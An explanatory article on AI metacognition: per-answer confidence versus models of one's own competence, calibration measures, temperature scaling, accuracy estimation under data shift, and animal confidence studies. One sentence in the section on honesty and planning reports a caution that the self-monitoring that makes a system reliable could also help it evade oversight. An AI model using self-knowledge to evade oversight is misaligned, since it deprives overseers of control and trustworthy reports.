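# Confidence in single answers and general models of one's own competence in AI systems

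## What is the difference between confidence in an answer and a model of one's own competence?

An AI system can estimate how likely one of its answers is to be right. It can also, at least in principle, have a general model of what it is good and bad at. Both are forms of metacognition, the psychologists' term for thinking about one's own thinking. Since about 2023, AI researchers have applied the term to language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it). A survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), *Metacognition in LLMs*, found no consensus on what the term means for a machine.

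Suppose a historian asks a language model for the year of the Treaty of Tordesillas, gets "1494", and asks how sure the model is. She then asks how many of 100 history questions of similar difficulty it would get right. Finally, she asks whether it should take on a month-long project in a digitised archive, reconstructing a merchant family's dealings from their letters, or leave the job to somebody else. The model might give each answer as a percentage. Its 95% for the treaty applies to a single date, while 80 out of 100 applies to a whole kind of task. To answer the third question sensibly, the model needs some picture of several of its abilities, including reading old handwriting, keeping hundreds of names apart, and catching a mistake made two weeks earlier.

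Per-answer confidence is an estimate of the probability that a particular answer, given or about to be given, is correct. A competence model is a standing estimate of one's own abilities across kinds of task, which the system can consult when deciding what to do. It has two parts. The level is how often the system is right overall, and the profile is which kinds of task it does better or worse. For example, two systems might both get 70% on a history test split evenly between dates and causes. One scores 70% on each half, while the other scores 95% on dates and 45% on causes. Their level is the same, so only the profile shows that the second system is less reliable on a question such as why the Thirty Years' War began.

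### Where the distinction comes from

The developmental psychologist John Flavell made a similar distinction in a 1979 paper on how children monitor their own learning. He separated metacognitive experiences, the feelings and judgements people have while working on something, from metacognitive knowledge, their beliefs about how they and others think. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, illustrate metacognitive knowledge with a person who believes she is better at tennis than at golf, which is a small part of a profile of her abilities. Flavell thought metacognitive experiences and knowledge were connected. A student who loses confidence over one question in a physics exam may come to think less of her aptitude for physics, and then not choose the subject again.

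Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, helped clarify what such judgements are for. They split the mind into an object level, which does the remembering or reasoning, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level. The meta-level receives information from the object level, which they called monitoring, and sends information back to start, continue or stop an activity, which they called control. They compared monitoring and control to the earpiece and mouthpiece of a telephone. Control needs monitoring alongside it because control alone gives the meta-level no information about what is happening at the object level.

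Nelson and Narens give the example of a student preparing for an exam. She judges how well she has learned each item, and stops studying it when that judgement reaches the standard she set herself. If it falls short, she picks a study method from what they call a metacognitive library, which lists how fast each method should work on each kind of item. The item judgement is close to per-answer confidence, and the library, which they liken to Flavell's metacognitive knowledge, is close to a profile.

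More recent work uses the terms "local" and "global". *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* (Rouault, Dayan and Fleming, 2019) uses "local confidence" for a person's confidence in one decision at about the time they make it, and "global" for estimates of their performance over many decisions. *Formation of global self-beliefs in the human brain* (Rouault and Fleming, 2020) extends "global" to people's estimates of their skills and abilities in general. Other papers, such as *Sociolinguistic Context Constrains Bilingual Advantages in Metacognition*, define the two terms only by timescale.

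If the difference is one of timescale, there may be no sharp boundary between the two, and many researchers take that view. Katyal and Fleming describe a student whose confidence in one answer informs her estimate of how she did on the whole exam, which in turn informs her estimate of her academic ability. On their account, people may build stable beliefs about themselves by pooling momentary confidence over longer and longer periods, and those beliefs may in turn influence momentary confidence. They add that nobody yet has a precise model of how the levels connect.

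The continuum is a plausible account of how people form beliefs about themselves, but a competence model still differs from a single confidence judgement in more than the range of questions it covers. It must also persist and be available when the system makes a choice. If a language model forecasts its performance on 100 history questions when asked and retains nothing afterwards, it has made a global estimate in the psychologists' sense, but this doesn't show that it has a competence model.

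### How to measure confidence

A system is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is separate from calibration and measures how far correct answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Psychologists usually call this metacognitive sensitivity, and they call it metacognitive bias when confidence is too high or too low on average. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) describes the three measures that AI researchers use most.

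Suppose a system answers ten questions and gets six right. It gives 90% confidence to five of its answers, four of which are right, and 50% confidence to the other five, two of which are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. It groups answers into bins by stated confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the answers, and a perfect score is zero. For example, if half the answers are given with 90% confidence and 80% of them are correct, and the other half are given with 50% confidence and 40% of them are correct, both gaps are 0.10, so the ECE is 0.10.

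The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A right answer at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, a wrong one at 90% adds 0.81, and any answer at 50% adds 0.25. For ten answers, with four right and one wrong at 90% and five at 50%, the total is 2.10 and the score is 0.21. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and a standard decomposition separates the two.

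AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 12 of them and ties in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and a score of 1 means every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

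The table puts this system, A, beside two others that also get six of the ten right.

| System | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on five answers (four right), 50% on five (two right) | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| B | 60% on all ten | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| C | 95% on the six right answers, 85% on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

System C separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but its 85% would badly mislead anyone who took it at face value. System B has a perfect ECE but doesn't help distinguish good answers from bad, because it gives every answer the same number, its level. Finlay and colleagues point out this weakness of ECE. A system can therefore have a low calibration error because its level is accurate, even if it has no information about individual answers.

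AUROC can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, half on dates and half on causes, and gets 90% of the dates and 30% of the causes right. If it assigns 90% confidence to every date and 30% to every cause, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.81, which looks impressive. But its AUROC among the dates alone is 0.5. The system has a profile of its accuracy by question type, but its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within a type. Katyal and Fleming warn of a related problem in psychology experiments. When difficulty varies within an experiment, people can use it as a cue, which makes their insight into their own performance look better than it is. A good score on a mixed test therefore doesn't show whether a system is judging its answers or recognising the type of question. Measuring discrimination within one narrow kind of task is more informative.

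### Before the attempt and after it

Confidence also depends on when somebody asks for it. In-advance confidence is an estimate of success before the attempt, and after-the-fact confidence is an estimate of correctness once an answer exists. Nelson and Narens distinguished prospective from retrospective judgements in people, and researchers now get both from language models with short prompts. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) first shows the model a problem, tells it not to attempt a solution, and asks for its chance of solving the problem, from 0 to 100%. Later it shows the problem with the model's answer and asks for the probability that the answer is correct.

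Finlay and colleagues argue that confidence before answering and confidence after answering are different quantities, and that neither approximates the other. Confidence before answering is the probability of success given only the question, across all the attempts the model might make. Confidence after answering is the probability that this particular answer is right, given the question, the reasoning and the answer itself. If a model solves a certain equation in six attempts out of ten, its confidence before answering should be 60%. On one attempt, it may check its solution in the equation, find that it fits, and rightly raise its confidence to 98%. On another, the solution may not fit, and its confidence should drop to 5%. The original 60% was still correct in both cases.

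Models judge their chance of being right somewhat better after answering than before. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence models stated before and after answering, on 1,800 questions in each subject area. The later estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones in nearly all settings. Most of the gains were modest, and the largest came in mathematics, where a long solution can reveal problems that are not apparent from the question alone. Confidence can also be measured during a task. For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers gave models multi-step programming tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of eventual success after every step, and again after submitting their work.

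An AI system can estimate its confidence in a single answer either before or after giving it, and the same is true of judgments about its general competence. The historian, for example, can ask for either kind of judgment at either time.

| | One answer | Many answers |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | Will you get the year of this treaty right? | How many of these 100 questions will you get right? |
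| After the fact | Is 1494 the right year? | How many of the 100 did you get right? |

*Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments* (Otomo and Kawachi, 2026) reports an experiment that measured people's confidence before and after both single trials and blocks of five. A person's confidence reliably rose and fell with their own performance only when they judged it afterwards, for both single trials and blocks.

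The top-left cell matters most for separating confidence from competence. Once the model has answered "1494", the probability that its answer is correct equals the probability that the treaty dates from 1494, so it can be estimated from history alone, without reference to the model. *Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2024) reserves "confidence" for a person's own decisions and "uncertainty" for the state of the world, but for a plain factual answer the two probabilities are equal. Before the model answers, there is no "1494" to assess, so the estimate has to be a forecast of what the model will produce. The model might base that forecast on a trace of the fact itself. It might instead recognise that the question is about an early modern treaty and rely on how well it usually does with those, in which case the per-answer estimate would be using a competence model.

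### Information in a system and information for a system

An engineer with the circuit diagram of a pocket calculator could work out exactly which multiplications it gets wrong. The calculator therefore contains all the information about its own competence, but no part of it stores that information in a form that another part could use to block a multiplication.

In *Précis of Beyond modularity*, the developmental psychologist Karmiloff-Smith (1994) proposed that child development consists partly of information already *in* a cognitive system gradually becoming explicit knowledge *to* that system. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, makes a finer distinction for AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks over many steps. It separates three kinds of information: what the system contains, which somebody examining its internal states could recover; what shapes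 the conclusions it reaches and keeps; and what is available to its self-assessment, which shapes its judgements about whether those conclusions are justified. Agolli argues that these can differ. For example, an agent looking for security flaws in software may rightly keep a finding because an internal signal marks the reasoning as sound, while the part of the agent that reviews the finding has no access to that signal and rejects the finding.

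The same split between report and behaviour can occur with competence. A system might drift towards tasks it does well without being able to report that it does them well. Or it might report its strengths accurately but not use that information when choosing tasks. Nelson and Narens allowed for something like the second case with their "spylike" mechanism, which has information about a system but no control over it.

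For language models, the gap matters in practice because researchers often use probes, small classifiers trained to read some fact off a model's internal activity. A successful probe proves that the information is present, but *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) warns that a probe alone does not show how the unmodified model uses that information. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) similarly criticises work that locates belief states inside a model without establishing that the model can use them in its behaviour. Liu and colleagues also survey evidence that models often carry internal information that predicts whether they will succeed, but often fail to adjust their behaviour to it.

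Fleming's account of people suggests one requirement for a representation the system can consult. For confidence to guide flexible behaviour, the brain has to broadcast it to many other processes, and this lets a person compare her chances at one task with her chances at another. In a machine, the corresponding evidence would be causal. If researchers altered the system's supposed estimate of its skill at archival work, and the system then began to accept or decline archival projects differently, the estimate would be part of a competence model. It would not be part of one if only the reading on the researchers' probe changed.

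Whether honest confidence requires a competence model depends on what counts as one. If recoverable information counts, it follows almost immediately that honest confidence requires a competence model, since an outsider could record a system's confidence on thousands of answers and use the averages to identify its strengths and weaknesses. Under the stricter definition above, the question is open, because a system could supply all of those confidences without having anything inside it that combines them or uses them to guide its behavior.

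### Honesty and planning

Honesty seems to call for confidence in individual answers. A doctor who consults a system about a patient wants to know whether to rely on this diagnosis, and an average accuracy of 85% doesn't tell her whether it is among the 15% that are wrong. Liu and colleagues give another medical example, in which the right output is sometimes "I don't know", followed by a referral to a clinician. Planning seems to call for a model of one's own competence, because a planner has to choose before any answer exists, often between tasks that have little in common. Rouault and colleagues note that people's global beliefs about their abilities influence which goals they pursue and how much effort they spend, and that people who expect to fail at something may never try it. If honesty and planning do draw on separate things, a developer could in principle supply one without the other.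 A developer might want to do this because, as Liu and colleagues caution, the same self-monitoring that makes a system more reliable might help it evade oversight.

The match may not be exact. When the historian asks whether the model can handle her archive, an honest reply describes its general competence. And a planner without a general model of its own competence might still choose tasks fairly well by getting a confidence estimate for each candidate before attempting any, then picking the one with the highest estimate.

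## Can one be calculated from the other?

Averaging a system's per-answer confidences gives its accuracy if the confidences are calibrated. In the other direction, a competence model can supply a rough confidence for any answer, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones on the same kind of question.

### From confidence to accuracy

Suppose a system answers history questions and states a confidence c(x) for each question x. Let Y be 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so that accuracy is the average of Y, written E[Y]. Calibration means that of all the answers with confidence p, a share p are right. Now sort the answers into piles by confidence:

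E[Y] = E[ E[Y | c(x)] ]

E[ E[Y | c(x)] ] = E[ c(x) ]

The top line holds for any system because overall accuracy is the average of the piles' accuracies, weighted by pile size. The bottom line replaces each pile's accuracy with its confidence, since the two are equal when the system is calibrated.

Suppose a system reports 0.9 confidence on half of the questions and 0.5 on the other half. If it is calibrated, its accuracy is the average of the two, 0.7, which can be calculated without marking any answers. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that the average confidence of a calibrated model is an unbiased and consistent estimate of its accuracy. This means the estimate is right on average and approaches the true figure as the number of answers grows.

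Averaging confidences also takes fewer questions than marking answers to reach a given precision. Each confidence in the example lies 0.2 from the mean, so the average over 25 random questions has a standard error of 0.2/√25 = 0.04. If a teacher marks the same 25 answers, the share correct has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3)/√25, or about 0.09. She would have to mark about 131 answers to bring that down to 0.04. Marks are noisier because each is either 1 or 0, even when the answer had an even chance of being right.

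This precision depends entirely on the calibration. A calibrated system that gives a confidence of 0.7 every time reveals its accuracy after one question, but only because somebody has already built its accuracy into its confidence. If the calibration is off by a constant amount, asking more questions doesn't remove the error. Suppose the system adds 0.1 to every confidence, so that it gives 1.0 and 0.6 instead of 0.9 and 0.5. The average over 25 questions is then 0.8, give or take 0.04. Over 10,000 questions it is 0.8, give or take 0.002, which is still 0.1 too high. The teacher's estimate has a smaller typical error than the biased average once she has marked 22 answers.

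Language models make errors of this kind. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and compared average stated confidence with accuracy for each type of question. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models had worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random and states its confidence accordingly.

### From confidence to a profile

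Taking the same average separately for each subject gives a profile. But this requires calibration within each subject, which overall calibration doesn't guarantee.

| | Dates | Causes | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right among answers given 0.9 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Right among answers given 0.5 | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 55% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The right-hand column shows perfect calibration, but the average confidence is the same in both subjects, so you can't tell from it that the system is 30 points better at dates. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) similarly points out that a language model could be underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about citations for theorems in functional analysis, yet perfectly calibrated across the two together.

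To give an accurate profile, average confidence has to equal accuracy within each group of questions. Detommaso and colleagues call this group-conditional unbiasedness. A system that assigned a confidence of 0.85 to every date and 0.55 to every cause would satisfy it. Multicalibration is stricter and requires calibration at every confidence level within every group. The system would have to assign 1.0 and 0.7 to the two halves of the dates, and 0.8 and 0.3 to the two halves of the causes.

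The groups can overlap, since a question may be both about mathematics and at high-school level. This makes multicalibration harder, because correcting one group can disturb another. Detommaso and colleagues therefore correct confidences step by step, using a set of marked answers. Their basic algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level that contributes most to the error, shifts those confidences by the average error there, and repeats. It provably stops after a limited number of rounds. They form the groups by clustering similar questions or by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each one.

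### What a system needs to do the averaging itself

An outsider with a log of the system's confidences can do all of this on a spreadsheet. To calculate its own level or profile this way, the system needs five things besides calibrated confidence.

- The questions have to be representative. If users happen to send only the easier half, the average comes out at 0.9, which is correct for those questions but 0.2 too high for history questions in general.
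- Something has to carry over from one answer to the next. A running total and a count are enough for the level, plus another pair of numbers for each subject in a profile. A language model that starts every conversation afresh and keeps no notes has neither.
- The system needs access to the confidences. If a separate program works them out and shows them only to the user, the system has nothing to average.
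- A profile also needs labels for kinds of task. Without them the system gets 0.7 for everything.
- It has to know that the answers were its own. The average over a file of somebody else's answers is somebody else's accuracy.

A designer could block the step from confidence to competence by leaving out any one of these five. Even a system that has all five and calculates an average has a competence model only if it keeps that average and can consult it when choosing what to do.

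The labels are hard to get right. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 316 tasks built from 31 tables of data, on subjects such as medicine, finance and transport. Each task was to predict one column of a table from the others. For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, differences between tables explained only 19% of the variation in performance. The other 81% was between tasks on the same table, so a label such as "medicine" would have been little help in predicting how well the model would do on a particular medical task. But some columns are harder to predict than others, and when the researchers adjusted for this by dividing the model's score by that of a conventional program trained on the same data, the share explained by the table rose to 53%.

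### From competence to confidence

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, which show how far a competence model can get with single answers:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated confidence and the accuracy of the answers that received it, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each confidence level and overall accuracy. Uncertainty is overall accuracy times the overall error rate, so it doesn't depend on the confidences.

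A system that always gives a confidence of 0.7, and is right 70% of the time, has a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The system that gives a confidence of 0.9 or 0.5 has the same reliability and uncertainty, but its accuracy at each confidence level differs from 0.7 by 0.2, so its resolution is 0.2² = 0.04 and its Brier score is 0.17. If it added 0.1 to every confidence, its reliability would rise to 0.1² = 0.01 and its Brier score to 0.18.

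*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* describes resolution as the improvement in score from replacing a constant forecast of the overall rate with the system's own forecasts, after recalibration. Resolution therefore measures what per-answer confidence adds to knowing the overall rate. The table applies this to the history questions, with each row calibrated overall.

| Basis of the confidence | Stated confidence | Resolution | Brier score |
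|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.7 for everything | 0 | 0.21 |
| Profile | 0.85 for dates, 0.55 for causes | 0.0225 | 0.1875 |
| Single answers | 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Single answers and subject | 1.0 or 0.7 for dates, 0.8 or 0.3 for causes | 0.065 | 0.145 |

The profile does better than the level, and adding it to the single-answer confidences improves them too. But it can't pick out the wrong dates, because it gives 0.85 to every answer about a date.

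Better statistics can't repair this afterwards either. Zhu and Ebert, who specialize in weather forecasting, point out that statistical correction can fix a forecaster's reliability but can't improve its resolution. If a forecaster says 70% every day, changing the 70 to another number won't help anyone tell which days will be wet. The information that separates good answers from bad has to come from the particular question or answer.

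Making the profile finer would not be enough to calculate confidence in a single answer. The profile could have separate entries for dates of treaties, then for treaties before 1500, then for Iberian treaties before 1500. If every question eventually had its own entry, the profile would be a list of confidences for individual questions, and *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) notes that multicalibration would then require the true probability for every case. Nobody could compile this list from past results, because a new question has none. Even a complete list would give only in-advance confidence, which is the same for a model's successful and failed attempts at a question.

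In practice, engineers combine the two sources. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that adds the model's record on similar past questions to existing confidence scores for an answer. That record is a kind of profile, but it is stored outside the language model, in a separate program. Relying on such records alone is risky because, according to *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026), confidence estimators trained on marked answers mostly learn which parts of the question set are easy, and this knowledge doesn't transfer to a new set. The paper proposes using signals from the model's own generation instead, such as the probability it assigned to each word it produced.

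### Temperature scaling

Calibration needs some information about past errors. Nobody can tell how often a score of 0.9 is right without comparing many such scores with the right answers. But a standard technique called temperature scaling shows that a calibrated system doesn't have to hold an estimate of its own error rate, which would be at least the level part of a competence model.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the image classifiers of the time were much more accurate than those of a decade earlier but badly overconfident. They argued that this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training penalty by becoming more confident. A classifier gives each possible label a raw score and then converts the scores into probabilities. Their remedy, temperature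 scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before the conversion. If T is above 1, the probabilities move closer together and confidence falls.

With two possible labels, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 0.75. A confidence of 0.5 stays at 0.5. The label with the highest score doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

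Engineers find T by running the network on labelled examples it didn't see in training and choosing the value that makes the correct labels most probable. When Guo and colleagues did this for a network that sorts small photographs into 100 categories, its expected calibration error fell from 16.53% to 1.26%. Corrections with many more fitted numbers generally did no better, and some did far worse.

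The network never uses the information about past errors in T, because its scores are divided by T only after it has produced them, and no part of the network has access to T. T measures how much the network overstates its confidence, not how often it is wrong, so two networks with a temperature of 2 could be right 40% and 90% of the time. Estimating accuracy would mean applying T to many answers and averaging the results, so all the requirements of aggregation apply again.

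One temperature may not be enough for a model that answers many kinds of questions. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) fits the correction separately for each language model on every new dataset or domain, and defends this as normal practice. Twenty domains would give twenty temperatures, which together would show where the model overstates its confidence most. This set of temperatures is closer to a profile, but the engineers have it rather than the model.

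Some methods don't need marked answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) calibrates a language model against the version that existed before it was trained to be an assistant. The information about errors comes from the original training, which compared the model's predictions with real text. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) asks a model the same question several times and uses agreement between the answers instead of marks. Agreement tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset, but it is only a proxy, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

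### Estimating accuracy when the questions change

Guo and colleagues assume that new examples come from the same source as the ones used to fit T, but users' questions rarely do. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a correction learned on one set of trivia questions carried over fairly well to science questions. Corrections carried over less well when they were learned on, or applied to, a set of questions about obscure people and things. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), researchers set a confidence threshold on one multiple-choice test and applied it to another. For two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, the threshold was so strict that no answers passed.

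This matters for averaging because estimating accuracy without marks is most useful when a system meets something new. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method that depends less on calibration. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 marked photographs correctly. An engineer finds the confidence threshold that exactly 200 of the 1,000 fall below, say 0.62. She then runs the classifier on 1,000 new, unmarked photographs. If 350 fall below 0.62, she estimates its accuracy on them at 65%.

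Garg and colleagues compared ATC with average confidence, applying temperature scaling first in both cases. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates in percentage points. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and Living-17 and Nonliving-26 are sets of broad categories drawn from it. "New subgroups" means that the test photographs show types within a category that were absent from training, such as unfamiliar breeds of dog.

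| Change in the photographs | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC is better throughout, but an estimate that is wrong by 18 points is of little use. Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can work for every kind of change without prior knowledge of the classifier or the change. For example, a model may correctly answer a question about who is prime minister of some country. After an election brings in a new prime minister, a model with no access to the news gives the same answer to the same question with the same confidence. Its accuracy on the question has dropped from 100% to zero, and no method can detect this from the questions and confidences alone.

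ATC's results support this. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) tested it on four language models that had to learn each task from a few examples in the prompt. On multiple-choice tasks, ATC's estimates were wrong by 20 to 38 points, against 5 to 13 for average confidence. The paper's own method trains a small program on tasks with known results to learn how the whole spread of confidences on a task relates to accuracy, then uses it to estimate accuracy on new tasks. On average, its estimates were as accurate as those from marking 40 answers per task, though no method was reliable in every setting. For two of the models, the best estimate of accuracy in a subject on one large exam was their average accuracy in the other subjects. This worked because they scored about 27% on the exam as a whole and varied little between subjects.

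Ren and colleagues also found that the spread of a model's outputs predicted its performance better than the model's own ratings did. They tested four models from 2023 and 2024, which predicted the probability of some outcome for each row of a table. The best guide to performance on a task was how widely those probabilities varied, since a model that gives nearly every row the same probability has usually failed to find a pattern. This spread explained about 60% of the variation in performance between datasets for GPT-4o, and 27% for a small Llama model. The researchers also gave the models a description of each task and asked them to rate how well they would do. The smaller models' ratings were unrelated to their results, and GPT-4o's were less informative than the spread of its probabilities.

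More recent work tries to compensate for lost calibration with information from elsewhere. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, argue that a model's biases grow when the data shift, so its own outputs are a poor guide to its accuracy. Their method measures how far the model agrees with a second, more general one. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) deals with medical images, where some conditions are much rarer than others, and fits a separate correction for each class. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) averages confidence separately for each verdict of a safety classifier, but notes that the averaging argument holds "within calibration, not through drift". Kivimäki and colleagues compared several estimators on shifting data and found that the best one depended heavily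 on the case.

The dependable remedy is to mark a few of the new answers. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) takes the average confidence on a large unmarked set and corrects it with a small marked one. Suppose a teacher marks 25 answers from the history system, which overstates every confidence by 0.1. The teacher measures the average gap between confidence and correctness on those answers, then subtracts it from the average confidence on thousands of unmarked answers. This removes the bias and leaves a standard error of √(0.17/25), or about 0.08, compared with 0.09 from the 25 marks alone.

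## Do people and animals have one without the other?

A system with calibrated confidence in single answers can estimate its overall accuracy by averaging that confidence, but only if it keeps the running result. Several animals show confidence in single choices, and the leading explanations of their behaviour don't involve a general estimate of their abilities. People have both, and they base their general estimates partly on their confidence in single judgements, though the two can still differ widely.

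### Monkeys that decline and rats that wait

Animals can't state their confidence as a percentage, so researchers offer them a bet. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, showed two monkeys a picture and, after a delay, tested whether they could pick it out from among others. On two-thirds of the trials, a monkey could decline the test and take a less attractive food rather than risk getting nothing. On the rest, it had to take the test. The monkey chose before the test pictures appeared, so it couldn't base its choice on whether one of them seemed familiar.

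A monkey that can tell whether it remembers should decline tests when it has forgotten, and so do better on the tests it chooses than on the tests it has to take. Hampton found this pattern, and *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an arctic fox, summarises how the results varied with the delay. The monkeys forgot more and declined more tests after longer delays, but when they were free to decline they stayed accurate even after long delays. A rule such as "decline after a long wait" wouldn't produce this accuracy, because a monkey following it would do no better on the long-delay tests it chose than on those it had to take.

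Later work supports the same conclusion. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a 2024 review, monkeys also tend to decline a memory test when the experimenter has shown them no picture to remember. *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025) tested six monkeys and found that they judged their memory accurately both during the delay before the test and at the test.

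A monkey that declines a test before seeing it is judging in advance whether it will get a single answer right. Its choices change from trial to trial within the same task, so they can't come only from knowing how well it usually does. They must depend on something that also changes, most likely its memory of that particular picture.

Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, measured confidence after the choice. They trained rats to sort odours into two categories, and made some odours harder to classify by moving them closer to the boundary between the categories. In one version, the reward for a correct choice came only after a delay, so a rat had to decide how long to wait for a reward that might never come. The rats waited longer when they were more likely to have chosen correctly. In a later rat experiment,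 *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, waiting time was a much better guide to confidence than reaction time.

### Reading confidence from the evidence

Suppose each odour is a mixture of A and B, and the rat should go left if A makes up more than half. Its nose gives a reading of the percentage of A, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10 points. If all mixtures are about equally common, then for a reading of x:

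probability of being right = Φ( |x − 50| / 10 )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. A reading of 52 gives a probability of 58%, and a reading of 70 gives 98%. Which side of 50 the reading falls on determines the rat's choice, and how far it is from 50 determines the rat's confidence. For its confidence, the rat therefore needs only what it already needs for its choice, plus a way of converting distance into willingness to wait.

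This account makes a different prediction from a simpler one, in which the rat has only learned which mixtures tend to go badly. If an easy mixture has 80% of A, the rat goes the wrong way only when its reading is more than 30 points too low, and even then the reading will usually fall just below 50. The rat should therefore have low confidence when it makes mistakes on easy mixtures. A rat that had only learned which mixtures are hard would be equally confident after right and wrong choices about the same mixture. Kepecs and colleagues recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, and found that many of them fired as the evidence account predicts. Learned associations between odours and outcomes couldn't readily explain the firing. They concluded that the brain can compute confidence "with relatively simple operations".

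Monkeys provide more direct evidence about where confidence comes from. In a standard task, a monkey watches moving dots and judges whether they drift left or right. On some trials it can instead take a "sure bet", a smaller but guaranteed reward. *Metacognition in human decision-making*, a review, describes recordings from neurons in the parietal cortex whose firing builds up with the evidence for one direction and also predicts when the monkey will take the sure bet. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, researchers used light to suppress neurons in a motion-sensitive brain area, which temporarily shifted both the monkeys' choices and their confidence. The monkeys were also more accurate when they turned down the sure bet than when it wasn't offered, the same pattern Hampton found in a different task.

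None of this requires the animal to represent itself, although the 10 in the formula is the error of the rat's own nose. If a cold doubled that error to 20 points, a reading of 70 would give the rat only an 84% chance of being right, and a rat that kept using the old conversion would be overconfident. *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence* describes confidence as a mapping from the state of the evidence to the probability of being right. Its model assumes that the subject implicitly knows this mapping and doesn't adjust it when the evidence becomes more erratic. Erratic evidence pushes the running total away from neutral faster, so the researchers predicted that it would raise confidence when the motion was weak.

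The conversion therefore contains some information about the animal's reliability, much as the temperature in temperature scaling contains information about a network's past errors. But the conversion applies to one judgement at a time, so an animal could have a well-tuned conversion for odours and another for moving dots without being able to compare them and decide which task to take on.

### The dispute over whether this is metacognition

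The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that such experiments don't show metacognition in animals. On his view, metacognition means representing one's own mental states as mental states, and a monkey can pass these tests without doing so. A monkey with a faint memory of a bird has a weak belief about a picture, and it wants the better food somewhat more than the lesser food. That belief and those desires are enough to make it decline, without any beliefs about its own beliefs.

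Proust (2019) rejects the assumption behind this argument. Developmental psychologists long held that people can access their mental states only by explicitly representing them, which requires an ability to read one's own mind that appears at around age five. They pointed out that three-year-olds can't reliably report what they do and don't know. Proust replies that those tests relied on speech, and that the animal experiments show metacognition without speech. On her account, a mental activity such as remembering produces cues about how well it is going, for example how quickly something comes to mind. An animal can use these cues to decide whether to continue, even if it has no concept of memory or of itself.

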